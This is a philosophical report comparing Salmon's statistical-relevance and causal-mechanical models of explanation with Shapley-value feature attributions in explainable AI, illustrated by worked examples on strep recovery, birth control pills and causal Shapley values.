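Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* describes a different problem, which Hempel had noticed. Suppose a patient recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Most people who take penicillin for this infection recover quickly, so we would have expected the patient to do so too. But if the patient has a strain that resists penicillin, we would have expected the opposite. Hempel therefore required of an explanation that no further known fact about the patient change the probability of recovery. This rules out explanations that omit a relevant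 fact, but not those that add an irrelevant one. It allows the vitamin C explanation, because no known fact about the people who took the vitamin changes their chance of recovery.

To test a treatment, medical researchers compare patients who received it with patients who didn't. A high recovery rate among treated patients is little evidence that the treatment works if untreated patients recover just as often, but a low rate can still be evidence that it works if untreated patients do even worse. Salmon concluded that a statistical explanation should cite facts that change the probability of the outcome, whether or not the resulting probability is high.

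### Relevance, homogeneous classes and screening off

A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant, but among women they are relevant. A factor's relevance therefore depends on the class, and the question we ask determines which class we start with. If we ask why a sample of some unspecified substance dissolved in water, it is relevant that the sample is table salt. If we ask why a sample of table salt dissolved, the starting class already contains only table salt, and all its members behave alike.

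Relevant factors divide a class into smaller classes with different probabilities. To estimate a man's chance of surviving another ten years, Salmon would take account of his age, his job as a steeplejack and his advanced lung cancer, but not his eye colour or the number on his licence plate. The division is complete when each class is homogeneous, meaning that no further factor changes the probability of the outcome within it. A factor counts only if one can check it without knowing the outcome. Otherwise, dividing the class into those who survived and those who died would always count as an explanation.

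Salmon thought that some classes really are homogeneous. As far as physicists know, nothing distinguishes a uranium atom that is about to decay from one that isn't. In medicine, researchers usually suspect that further relevant factors exist but don't know what they are. Salmon called the medical kind of class "epistemically homogeneous" because it is homogeneous only relative to present knowledge.

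He also ruled out unnecessary divisions. Splitting patients by eye colour leaves fewer cases from which to estimate each probability, and it adds nothing if the probabilities are the same. He therefore required the classes, or cells, of a homogeneous partition to all have different probabilities.

Requiring statistical relevance still doesn't rule out mere symptoms. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable but doesn't explain it. Suppose the air pressure drops sharply on one day in ten, and a storm follows on 60% of those days and never on other days. Suppose also that a barometer is right about the pressure 90% of the time, whether or not the pressure has dropped. The probability of a storm is then 6% on an average day and 30% on a day when the barometer falls. On a day when the pressure drops, the probability is 60% whatever the barometer shows.

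The drop in pressure thus makes the barometer irrelevant, or "screens off" the barometer from the storm. The barometer doesn't screen off the pressure, because learning about the pressure still raises the probability from 30% to 60%. In general, D screens off C from B within A if

P(B | A, C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C).

Salmon's rule was to drop any factor that another factor screens off. This excluded the barometer without mentioning causes, and he hoped it would exclude other symptoms too.

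### Explaining a recovery from strep

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three pieces of information that make up an explanation of why a member x of class A has property B:

1. the prior probability of B in the whole class A
2. a homogeneous partition of A, with the probability of B in each cell
3. the cell to which x belongs

In the strep example, suppose 1,000 people have the infection. Half of them take penicillin, and a fifth of each half have a resistant strain. Penicillin helps only against ordinary strains, and no other factor is relevant to a quick recovery.

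| Strain | Penicillin | Patients | Quick recoveries | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 400 | 360 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary | No | 400 | 160 | 0.4 |
| Resistant | Yes | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Resistant | No | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

Of the 1,000 patients, 600 recover quickly, so the prior probability of quick recovery is 0.6. The four combinations of strain and treatment form only two cells, because three have the same probability. One cell contains the 400 treated patients with an ordinary strain, and the other contains the remaining 600. If a treated patient with an ordinary strain recovers quickly, the explanation is that the prior probability was 0.6, that the two cells have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and that this patient belongs to the first.

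Dividing the patients by treatment alone would give a probability of quick recovery of 0.8 for the treated and 0.4 for the untreated. But the treated group would not be homogeneous, because it would include 400 patients with a 0.9 chance and 100 with a 0.4 chance. Dividing each of the four rows by eye colour would only create more cells with the same probabilities.

Salmon also proposed a measure of how much a class varies. It is the squared difference between each member's cell probability and the prior probability, averaged over the class and multiplied by 4. For the strep patients, this gives 4 × (0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2²) = 0.24. The measure is 0 for a homogeneous class and reaches its maximum of 1 when half the class has the property and the partition perfectly separates the members that have it from those that don't, as when half of a series of coin tosses use a two-headed coin and half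 a two-tailed one.

### Improbable outcomes and opposite outcomes

Under this model, an explanation doesn't have to make its outcome probable. For example, paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, but only about a quarter of them get it. A doctor who knew that a patient had untreated syphilis would still predict that the patient would not develop paresis. But if the patient did develop it, the untreated syphilis would surely be part of the explanation.

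Salmon's model allows an explanation to make its outcome less probable, which is harder to accept. Suppose a patient with a resistant strain takes penicillin and recovers quickly. Learning that the strain is resistant lowers the probability of recovery from 0.6 to 0.4, but Salmon would count it as part of the explanation. He even allowed cases in which the probability stays the same. Suppose a game uses three coins equally often, with chances of heads of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The prior probability of heads is 0.5, and learning that a toss used the fair coin leaves it at 0.5. Salmon thought the choice of coin still explained the result, because it placed the toss in the right cell of a relevant partition.

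The same facts can also explain opposite outcomes. Of the 400 treated patients with an ordinary strain, 360 recover quickly and 40 don't. The prior probability, the partition and the cell are the same for all 400, so the facts that explain a quick recovery also explain a slow one. Hempel's account doesn't allow this, because the same premises can't make both an outcome and its opposite highly probable.

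Salmon's defence works well for radioactive decay. If nothing distinguishes an atom that decays this minute from one that doesn't, there is nothing more to know about either, and we understand both outcomes equally well. It works less well for strep, because 40 patients probably recovered slowly for some reason, such as missed doses, and someone who asks why wants to know that reason. Salmon could consistently reply that the cell isn't really homogeneous and the explanation is therefore incomplete, but then hardly any medical explanation is complete by his standard.

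The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another possibility, that statistical theories explain why an outcome has a certain probability but not why it occurred in a particular case. On that view, facts about penicillin explain why 90% of a group recover quickly, and we don't have to say that the same facts explain both a quick recovery and the lack of one. But this gives up Salmon's aim of explaining single events.

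### One set of statistics, several causal stories

Salmon argued that someone with a complete explanation of this kind knows every factor relevant to the outcome and at what odds to bet on it. "What more could one ask of an explanation?" he wrote. One could still want to know what caused the outcome, and near the end of the same paper Salmon conceded that he would have "serious misgivings" about his model if causation could not be analysed in statistical terms.

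Statistical relevance relations can't, in general, determine what causes what. Suppose a daily survey records whether people exercised, were in a good mood and slept well. They exercise on half of all days. Their mood is good on 90% of the days when they exercise and 10% of the days when they don't. They sleep well after 80% of good-mood days and 20% of bad-mood days, whether or not they exercised. At least two causal structures fit these figures. In a chain, exercise improves mood, and a good mood improves sleep. With a common cause, a good mood makes people both exercise more and sleep better, and exercise has no effect on sleep.

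| Probability of sleeping well | Chain | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| On an average day | 50% | 50% |
| On days with exercise | 74% | 74% |
| On days with a good mood | 80% | 80% |
| On days with exercise and a good mood | 80% | 80% |
| If everyone had to exercise | 74% | 50% |

The first four rows come from the survey and are the same for both stories. The last row differs, because making people exercise improves their sleep only if exercise affects it. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the stories, since every combination of exercise, mood and sleep has the same probability in both. Information about timing might help, for example if people reported that their mood improved only after exercising, but timing isn't a relation of statistical relevance.

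Salmon's model gives the same explanation of a good night's sleep in both cases. Mood screens off exercise, so the partition has one cell for good moods and one for bad moods, and exercise drops out. That is right if mood is the common cause, but in the chain exercise is a real cause of good sleep, and the model drops it because mood lies between them. The same problem arises with three possible explanations of measles that Salmon himself mentions: the spots, contact with an infected person, and the virus. Once we know that the virus is present, neither the spots nor the contact changes the probability of the disease, so the model drops both, even though the contact led to the infection and the spots are a symptom.

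*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that a causal graph and its probabilities determine the statistics, but that different graphs can produce the same statistics. The statistics still rule out some graphs. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed that two graphs imply the same independences if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders (variables that two others both cause), a result summarised in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023).

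The chain, the common cause and a chain running backwards from sleep to exercise all connect the same pairs and have no colliders. If exercise and sleep both affected mood, mood would be a collider, and exercise and sleep would be unrelated in the population as a whole, but in the survey they are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to a 1993 book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines for theorems on exactly how much causal structure the statistics leave undetermined.

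Nancy Cartwright had argued in an influential 1979 criticism of Salmon's model that a cause shows up as a change in probability only when one holds the other causes fixed, so inferring causes from statistics requires some causal knowledge. Suppose 500 strep patients are severely ill and 500 are mildly ill, and doctors give penicillin to 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover quickly with penicillin and 30% without it. Among mild cases, the figures are 90% and 80%. Overall, only 58% of treated patients recover quickly, compared with 70% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were severely ill.

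Salmon's model accounts for severity, because severity is relevant and the partition will include it. But the number of bacteria left on the second day is relevant too. If penicillin works only by reducing that number, holding the number fixed makes penicillin irrelevant. To find the effect of the drug, one should hold severity fixed but not the number of bacteria, because severity influences who gets the drug, whereas the number of bacteria is a result of taking it. This difference is causal, and a test of statistical relevance does not detect it, since both factors pass.

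Salmon had met a version of this difficulty in his own paper. Two actors fall ill after eating the same spoiled meal, and the theatre cancels the performance. He wanted to show that the meal explains their illness and the cancellation doesn't, so he needed the meal to screen off the cancellation, but in ordinary data it may not. Suppose a spoiled meal makes both actors ill 80% of the time, and the theatre cancels only when both are ill. Even if we already know the meal was spoiled, learning that the theatre cancelled raises the probability that both are ill from 80% to 100%.

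To get round this, Salmon imagined an experiment in which someone decides whether to cancel regardless of whether the actors are ill. The probability of illness after a spoiled meal is then 80% whether or not they cancel. This is the right answer, but it depends on setting the cancellation instead of observing it. Salmon had introduced screening off to avoid needing a separate idea of causation, but this experiment relies on one.

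### Relevance as evidence, processes as explanation

Salmon (1978) returned to the subject in *Why Ask, "Why?"*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. According to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, by the time of his 1984 book, *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, Salmon had concluded that statistical relevance alone could not give a satisfactory account of explanation. In a 1997 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that relations of statistical relevance "lack explanatory import" without information about the connecting causal processes.

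Salmon replaced the old model with a two-stage account. A researcher first finds out which factors are statistically relevant to an outcome. These relations are evidence of some causal connection, but they also need explaining. The researcher then explains them by tracing the physical processes that produced the outcome. For strep, the first stage gives the table of recovery rates, and the second describes how penicillin enters the blood, reaches the bacteria and kills them. For the storm, the researcher would find processes leading from the low pressure to both the storm and the barometer, but none leading from the barometer to the storm.

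Salmon needed a way to recognise a causal process without assuming that it was causal. He suggested that such a process can carry a mark. If someone scuffs a baseball in flight, the scuff stays on the ball. If someone changes the shape of a moving shadow by putting an object in the light, the change lasts only as long as the object keeps pace with the shadow. The ball's flight is therefore a causal process, but the shadow's movement isn't. When two causal processes meet and each leaves a lasting change in the other, as when two cars collide and dent each other, Salmon called the meeting a causal interaction.

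This definition depends on what would happen if someone marked the ball, even if nobody ever does. Salmon disliked relying on such hypothetical claims, and in 1994 he replaced marks with conserved physical quantities, such as momentum and electric charge. He now defined a causal process as one that carries some amount of a conserved quantity.

### Losing relevance again

Hitchcock objected in *Discussion: Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995) that neither version of Salmon's theory distinguishes the relevant features of a process from the irrelevant ones. Suppose a billiard player strikes the cue ball, which then hits another ball. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and may also leave a chalk mark on it. The ball carries both across the table, and Salmon's original theory counts its movement as a causal process. But the theory gives us no way to tell that the momentum affects where the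 second ball goes and the chalk doesn't. The revised theory has the same gap, because a ball can carry several conserved quantities, and most of them make no difference to its path.

Hitchcock also used Salmon's most famous example against his later theory. Salmon had rejected Hempel's account because it let birth control pills explain why John Jones, who takes his wife's pills, doesn't become pregnant. Salmon's own theory has the same problem. The pills dissolve, enter Jones's blood and pass through his body, and these are all causal processes leading up to a year in which he doesn't become pregnant. Tracing them carefully wouldn't show that the pills are irrelevant.

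Tracing processes can also leave out information that matters. When a gas expands into a larger container, its final pressure depends on how an enormous number of molecules move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even an account that traced every molecule would omit the fact that they could have moved in countless other ways and produced the same pressure. An engineer who wants to know why the pressure fell learns more from the change in volume than from the path of any molecule.

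Salmon accepted in 1997 that causal processes weren't enough and said that an explanation needs both processes and statistical relevance. This handles the Jones example, since the pills don't change the probability that a man becomes pregnant. It is less clear whether it handles the exercise and sleep example. The survey can't distinguish the chain from the common cause, and a physiologist would probably find physical processes connecting exercise, mood and sleep either way. She would still need to know which of these processes affect how well people sleep.

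James Woodward's interventionist account, developed most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003), addresses this by requiring an explanation to show how the outcome would have been different if someone had changed its causes. Taking the pills away from Jones would change nothing, so they don't explain why he isn't pregnant. Wiping the chalk off the ball wouldn't alter its path, but striking the ball harder would. If the chain is correct, making people exercise raises the share who sleep well from 50% to 74%, so exercise helps explain good sleep even though mood screens it off. If mood is the common cause, the share stays at 50%, and exercise explains nothing about sleep. The change must be an intervention, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the factor being changed. Forcing people to exercise outdoors, for example, would be a poor test if fresh air also helped them sleep. This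 condition is itself causal, so Woodward doesn't define causation in terms of something simpler, which Salmon had hoped to do. A table of observed frequencies also isn't enough to apply Woodward's account, because finding out what an intervention would do takes an experiment or prior knowledge of the causes.

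## Are Shapley attributions statistical-relevance explanations?

Salmon's statistical-relevance model explains an outcome by its prior probability, a partition of the reference class into cells with different probabilities, and the cell that the case belongs to. Shapley attributions for a model that predicts probabilities start from nearly the same information. But instead of reporting the cells, they divide the difference between the predicted probability and a baseline among the features, and they give some of the credit to facts that Salmon's model was designed to exclude.

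### Matching the three items

| Salmon's explanation | Shapley attribution |
|---|---|
| Prior probability of the outcome in the starting class | Baseline, the average prediction over the background cases |
| Relevant factors, which divide the class into cells | Features that the model takes as input |
| The cell the case belongs to, with its probability | The case's full feature values, with the prediction f(x) |

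If the model's predictions are right on average, the baseline equals the prior probability. The baseline and the prior both depend on a choice of population. For Salmon, the question determines the starting class, while a SHAP user picks the background cases that the software averages over. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, makes this choice depend on the aims of the person asking. In one example, Bert and Ernie have identical records in a diabetes data set. Bert wants to lower his risk without eating fewer carbohydrates, and Ernie wants to lower his without eating less fat. Watson computes their attributions over different parts of the data, so the same record gets two sets of attributions.

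The second row of the table is a looser match. Salmon's partition had to use every relevant factor and no irrelevant ones, whereas a model's features are whatever its builders chose to include. If they left out missed doses, missed doses can't get an attribution, however much they affect recovery. The list is always complete for the model's own output, though, because an ordinary trained model's output depends only on its inputs. Once we know all of them, no further fact can change the prediction. Salmon could find this kind of homogeneity in only a few real-world cases, such as radioactive decay.

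A case's feature values place it in a cell, but Salmon also merged cells with equal probabilities. In his strep example, this puts patients with a resistant strain in the same cell whether or not they get penicillin, which shows that the drug doesn't help them.

Salmon wanted to explain why a particular patient recovered quickly. An attribution concerns the predicted chance of a quick recovery, so it is the same for all treated patients with an ordinary strain, whether or not they have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we want to explain the probability, we can deduce it from a theory, and it is unclear what a special model of statistical explanation would add. For a trained model, the deduction is the calculation of f from the feature values. Shapley attributions summarise many such calculations, most for other inputs.

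### Probabilities by cell, or shares of a gap

Suppose a model reproduces the strep recovery rates exactly, with a baseline of 0.6. For a treated patient with an ordinary strain, penicillin adds 0.2 if it is revealed first and 0.25 if it is revealed second, so its attribution is the average, 0.225. The strain adds 0.05 if revealed first and 0.1 if revealed second, so its attribution is 0.075. The two attributions sum to 0.3, the difference between the baseline and the model's prediction of 0.9.

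A second hospital has the same mix of patients but different recovery rates.

| Strain | Penicillin | Share of patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary | No | 40% | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Resistant | Yes | 10% | 0.4 | 0.525 |
| Resistant | No | 10% | 0.4 | 0.075 |

The average is again 0.6, and a treated patient with an ordinary strain again gets 0.225 for penicillin and 0.075 for the strain. But in the second hospital penicillin raises the chance of a quick recovery by 0.45 whatever the strain, while in the first it doesn't help against resistant strains. A doctor who sees only this patient's attributions can't tell which hospital they come from. Attributions for other kinds of patient would help, but Salmon's explanation of this one patient's recovery already contains all the rates.

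An explanation in Salmon's format can be too long to read, while thirty Shapley attributions fit on a page. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, and nobody could read a list of that many cells unless most of them had the same probability.

The two methods also disagree about facts that leave the probability unchanged. In Salmon's three-coin game, the use of the fair coin helps explain a toss even though it leaves the chance of heads at 0.5, because Salmon judged relevance by whether the coins differ in their chances of heads. If the coin is a model's only feature, the fair coin's attribution is 0, because an attribution measures how far the coin used moves the prediction from the average, and the fair coin doesn't move it.

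### Birth control pills for men

To work out Shapley attributions for John Jones, the man who takes birth control pills, suppose a model predicts a 0.2 chance of pregnancy for a woman who isn't on the pill, 0.02 for a woman who is, and 0 for any man. Half the people in the data are men, and half of each sex take the pill, so the baseline is (0.2 + 0.02 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.055.

For a man on the pill, learning his sex first lowers the prediction from 0.055 to 0, and learning about the pill then changes nothing. Learning about the pill first lowers the prediction from 0.055 to 0.01, and learning his sex then lowers it to 0. Averaged over the two orders, the changes are −0.0325 for sex and −0.0225 for the pill.

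| Person | Prediction | Sex | Pill use | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man on the pill | 0 | −0.0325 | −0.0225 | −0.055 |
| Man not on the pill | 0 | −0.0775 | +0.0225 | −0.055 |
| Woman on the pill | 0.02 | +0.0325 | −0.0675 | −0.035 |
| Woman not on the pill | 0.2 | +0.0775 | +0.0675 | +0.145 |

The pill gets about 41% of the credit for the prediction about Jones, although it is irrelevant for every man. If a man doesn't take the pill, that gets an attribution of +0.0225, as if it put him at risk.

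Sex and pill use are independent here, so the observational and interventional rules agree. Making the data more realistic doesn't solve the problem. If only 1% of men take the pill, the interventional attribution of the pill stays at −0.0225, and the observational one is about −0.018, which is still a third of the total.

Salmon's partition of the same population has three cells: men, women on the pill and women not on the pill. Jones belongs to the first, whose description doesn't mention pills. SHAP correctly gives the pill an attribution of 0 if the background cases are all men. But the baseline then equals Jones's prediction of 0, so there is no difference to divide among the features, and sex also gets 0.

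A forecaster who knows that someone is on the pill, but not whether that person is a man, should lower her forecast to 0.01. The pill's attribution of −0.0225 is correctly half of that drop. But it is a poor answer to why the model returned 0 for Jones, since the model would have returned 0 without the pills. Shapley attributions thus include the same irrelevant fact in the explanation as Hempel's account does.

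### Why averaging breaks the screening-off rule

Salmon would drop the pill from the explanation of why Jones did not become pregnant, because being male screens it off from pregnancy. The same rule excludes the unreliable copy in the earlier example, because the original input screens it off, but observational attributions give the copy 0.2 out of the total gap of 0.5.

In both cases, the screened-off feature gets its credit from the ordering that reveals it first. Under Salmon's rule, this contribution doesn't count if the feature adds nothing once the other feature is known.

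The interventional value function gives the copy no credit, as Salmon would, but it can still credit the pill in a man's prediction because the model uses the pill for women. So neither value function obeys the screening-off rule in general.

If we counted only what each feature adds when it is revealed last, the copy and the pill would get 0, but the remaining credit would not add up to the gap. Sex would get −0.01 of a gap of −0.055, and the original input would get 0.1 of a gap of 0.5. Scores based on logical sufficiency avoid this problem by dividing a total of 1 instead of the gap, and they give all of it to Jones's sex.

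### Do Salmon's reasons for giving up his model still apply?

Salmon gave up the statistical-relevance model because statistical relevance alone doesn't explain, and it can't establish what causes what. The second problem largely disappears for questions about a trained model, because anyone who can run the model can change one input, hold the others fixed and see what happens to the output.

Suppose a model trained on the earlier survey of exercise, mood and sleep predicts a 0.8 chance of sleeping well if mood is good and 0.2 if it is bad, whatever the value for exercise. Its average prediction is 0.74 on days with exercise and 0.26 on other days, so exercise is statistically relevant to the prediction. But the exercise input has no effect, and running the model twice with the same mood and different values for exercise is enough to show this.

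This requires access to the model, which Mase and colleagues didn't have for COMPAS. The observational rule gives up this advantage even when the analyst has the model, because it uses only how predictions vary among real cases. On a day with exercise and a good mood, it gives exercise 0.12 of the 0.3 gap between the baseline of 0.5 and the prediction. The interventional rule changes the inputs as an experimenter would, and it gives exercise 0. It therefore handles the objection about causes better, even though it fails on the pill.

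For questions about the world, the objection applies in full. The survey data look the same whether exercise improves sleep through mood or mood is a common cause of both, so a learning algorithm would produce the same model in either case. No attribution method applied to that model can show which case is true.

A feature with a large attribution can also be an effect of what the model predicts, rather than a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a flagpole whose height explains the length of its shadow, although one can just as easily calculate the height from the shadow and the angle of the sun. If a model learned to do this, a large attribution for a long shadow might help explain why the model predicted a tall pole, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is tall. Models that diagnose a disease from its symptoms also predict a cause from its effects.

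### A second stage for a neural network

The second stage of Salmon's later account is to trace the processes behind the relevant factors. For a neural network, this means describing how layers of simple units turn the inputs into the prediction, with each unit combining the numbers it receives and passing on a result.

A very small network can produce the predictions in the pill example. Let w be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let p be 1 for someone on the pill and 0 for everyone else. A single hidden unit h adds w and p and subtracts 1, then passes on the result if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. The prediction is

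0.2w − 0.18h.

The hidden unit is 1 only for a woman on the pill, and it lowers her predicted chance from 0.2 to 0.02. For a man it is 0 whether or not he takes the pill. This description explains why the pill matters for women and not for men, which Jones's two attributions don't show.

Large networks have far too many units to describe one by one. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that researchers should borrow the discovery strategies of the life sciences to find a network's functional organisation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, sketch how Salmon's causal-mechanical account would apply to an 18-layer network that classifies breast density in mammograms. They treat the layers' operations as causal processes and the signals between units as causal interactions. They would stop at the units and connections, and go down to the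 electrical circuits only if the hardware turned out to affect the classification.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez calls this causal talk "purely analogical". Salmon's causal processes are physical, but the network's units pass only numbers to each other. The computer's circuits do contain physical processes, but Páez sees no way to match them with the network's mathematical operations, and different runs may use different parts of the hardware.

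This is a good objection to using Salmon's definition of a causal process, but a second stage doesn't need that definition. Setting h to 0 for a woman on the pill raises her predicted chance from 0.02 to 0.2, which is the kind of dependence Woodward's account requires. Páez himself thinks a counterfactual theory such as Woodward's would suit networks better, though he adds that it has its own problems.

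Hitchcock's objection to Salmon would also apply to tracing signals without changing them. The value p = 1 travels to the hidden unit for a man just as it does for a woman, much as the pills travel through Jones's blood. One has to change p to learn that it makes no difference to the prediction for him.

### Do philosophers count attributions as explanations?

The comparison with Salmon's statistical-relevance model is this report's own and doesn't come from the philosophers whose verdicts follow. Erasmus and colleagues apply Hempel's statistical model instead, and Páez also uses Hempel's model in his reply to them. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, list Salmon's model among accounts of explanation.

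Watson thinks that attributions can explain a model's predictions if they are causal, suit the person who asks for them, and have survived severe tests, meaning tests that would probably have exposed a mistake. He follows Woodward in taking a causal explanation to be information about what would change the output. The standard attributions for Jones fail the causal condition because removing the pill would not change the output. Watson's version of Shapley values, which fits the background cases to the person's question, could avoid the mistake by comparing Jones only with other men.

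Watson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi also developed the "explanation game", in which the players improve an explanation over several rounds. They score it for accuracy, simplicity and relevance, and the person asking decides how much error, complexity and irrelevance she will accept. "He is a man" does well on all three as an explanation of Jones's prediction. The Shapley attributions are less simple, and they include a feature that isn't responsible for the output. The game therefore allows Shapley attributions as explanations but doesn't guarantee that they will score best.

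Erasmus and colleagues hold that even the most complex network is explainable. Given all the weights in the mammogram network and all the pixel values in an image, one can deduce the classification. The deduction is far too long for anyone to follow, but they argue that an explanation can be too complex to understand and still be an explanation. They say SHAP and LIME provide "interpretations", which turn an explanation people can't understand into one they can. The new explanation covers a single prediction and only approximates the original.

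That description fits LIME better than SHAP. LIME approximates the model near one input, whereas SHAP uses averages over the whole population to divide the gap between a prediction and the model's average prediction. For Jones, the attributions add up to the right prediction, since 0.055 − 0.0325 − 0.0225 = 0. But they fail as an approximation when we know only that he is a man, which is enough to settle his prediction. They then give 0.055 − 0.0325 = 0.0225, while the model's average prediction for men is 0.

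Erasmus and colleagues might still accept Jones's attributions as a bad explanation of his prediction. They discuss Kyburg's example of the salt and the dissolving spell, and hold that adding an irrelevant premise to a valid deduction makes the explanation worse but doesn't stop it from being one. Salmon thought the result was no explanation at all. His view seems better here, because someone who believed that the pill had lowered Jones's score would be mistaken about how the model treats men.

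Páez denies that the deduction from weights is a scientific explanation. Hempel required general laws, and a list of one network's weights is a collection of particular facts. Páez also argues that nobody can verify the list, because many different sets of weights would make equally accurate predictions. The second argument is weak because, although one can't infer the weights from the training data, whoever has the network can read them.

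Páez is more convincing about statistical explanation. Erasmus and colleagues use the training procedure and data to explain why the mammogram network is usually right. Páez replies that this doesn't explain any particular classification, just as knowing that a reliable model usually recognises cats tells us nothing new about how it recognised this one. He also considers statistical laws that link features to outputs, which come closest to Salmon's model. He objects that tools such as LIME find features that matter for one image, and that these findings don't carry over to similar images. Shapley attributions have the same limitation. The pill's attribution is −0.0225 for men who take it and three times as large for women who take it.

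Páez would stop calling these methods explanations and ask whether they help people understand a system. His earlier paper *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that this shift also lets us relax the requirement that explanations be true. He judges understanding by what people can do with it, such as correctly working out what would happen if something were different. By this test, Salmon's three cells are more useful than Jones's attributions. From the cells, a reader can tell what the model would predict for Jones without the pill, or for a woman in his place. A reader who has only −0.0325 and −0.0225 would probably get the prediction for Jones without the pill wrong.

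Boge and Mosig are more hopeful, but about explaining real phenomena. They argue that the outputs of such methods, including Shapley values, can help scientists do this, although the outputs usually aren't explanations themselves. They use scurvy to show why explanation matters. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, but the remedy kept failing because sailors boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, and nobody understood why these changes mattered. The failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C, and its role in making collagen then revealed how the disease works.

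The history of scurvy follows the two stages of Salmon's later account, since researchers found a relevant factor first and a mechanism much later. An attribution that picks out an unexpected gene or blood marker could provide the first stage, as Lind's lemons did. Boge and Mosig insist that researchers must then be able to test the result, as they would any scientific explanation. The figure of −0.0225 doesn't imply any particular result if Jones stops taking the pill, so a researcher has to turn it into a claim about what depends on what before she can test it. Running the model without the pill refutes the obvious claim, that the pill lowers his predicted chance of pregnancy.

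## Does adding a causal graph turn attributions into causal explanations?

A loan applicant who gets a raise will probably save more as well, and a lender's model may use both her income and her savings. To work out how the raise would change her score, one has to know how it would change her savings. The causal value function uses this kind of knowledge, in the form of a causal graph of the features. It fills in the unknown features as they would be if someone had set the known ones by acting on the world:

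v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where X stands for all the features together. Janzing and colleagues had used the same "do" for typing numbers into a program, which leaves the other inputs alone. Here it stands for changing the applicant herself, and her other features may change in response.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

Suppose a warning system for drivers outputs feature 1, which is 1 if the road is wet and 0 if it is dry, so f = x₁. The road is wet on half of all days. Feature 2, which the model ignores, agrees with feature 1 on 90% of days. This is the earlier example of an unreliable copy, but now the reason the two features agree also matters. Feature 2 might record whether a passing driver reported a wet road, so that the wet road causes the report. It might record whether the next street is wet, so that rain causes both streets to be wet. Or it might record rain,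 which causes the wet road.

In all three cases, someone who observes that feature 2 is 1 should put the probability of a wet road at 0.9. Setting feature 2 to 1 by making it rain, if someone could, would also raise the probability to 0.9. Setting it by getting a driver to file a false report, or by hosing down the next street, would leave the probability at 0.5, because neither action would wet the road.

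On a day when both features are 1, v(none) is 0.5 and v(1) and v(both) are 1 under every graph, but v(2) depends on the graph. If feature 2 is the report or the next street, v(2) is 0.5, and the attributions are 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. If feature 2 is the rain, v(2) is 0.9, and the attributions are 0.3 and 0.2. The data and the model are the same in all three cases, so an analyst can't work out from them which attributions to use, just as she couldn't tell from the survey of exercise, mood and sleep what causes what.

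### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) combines the causal value function with the usual average over all feature orders, so its attributions satisfy all four Shapley axioms. It also splits each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the average prediction when the feature's value is entered into the model and the distribution of the still-unknown features is held fixed. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response.

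When feature 2, rain, comes first in the order, its direct effect is 0 because the model doesn't use it. But rain raises the chance of a wet road from 0.5 to 0.9, so its indirect effect is 0.4. When the road comes first, rain adds nothing. Rain's attribution, the average over the two orders, is therefore 0.2 and entirely indirect, while the road's 0.3 is entirely direct.

Interventional attributions contain only direct effects. To show what this leaves out, Heskes and colleagues trained a model made of decision trees to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the long-term trend, the season and the weather. They then compared its predictions for two days in 2012 with almost the same temperature, October 10 (13 °C, 6,117 rentals) and December 3 (13.27 °C, 6,241 rentals). The interventional attributions were much the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature,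 even though 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal attributions gave credit to both season and temperature, and they differed between the two days.

This is a good illustration because season clearly affects temperature and not the reverse. But it can't test which attributions are correct, because there is no independent standard to compare them with. Heskes and colleagues say that user studies are still needed. The interventional attributions also correctly show that the model responds to 13 °C in much the same way on both days. They are worse only for someone who thinks of a day's temperature as partly a result of its season.

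### Counting causes before their effects

A year earlier, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) had kept the observational value function but averaged only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This keeps three of the four Shapley axioms but gives up symmetry, so a cause needn't share credit equally with an effect that carries the same information.

If feature 2 is the driver's report, the road must come first, so the road receives 0.5 and the report receives 0. If feature 2 is rain, the rain must come first and receives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for the road. If feature 2 is the next street, neither feature causes the other, so both orders count. Each cell of the table lists the attribution of feature 1 (the road), then that of feature 2.

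| Method | Feature 2 is a report | Feature 2 is the next street | Feature 2 is rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Observational | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Causal | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4 |

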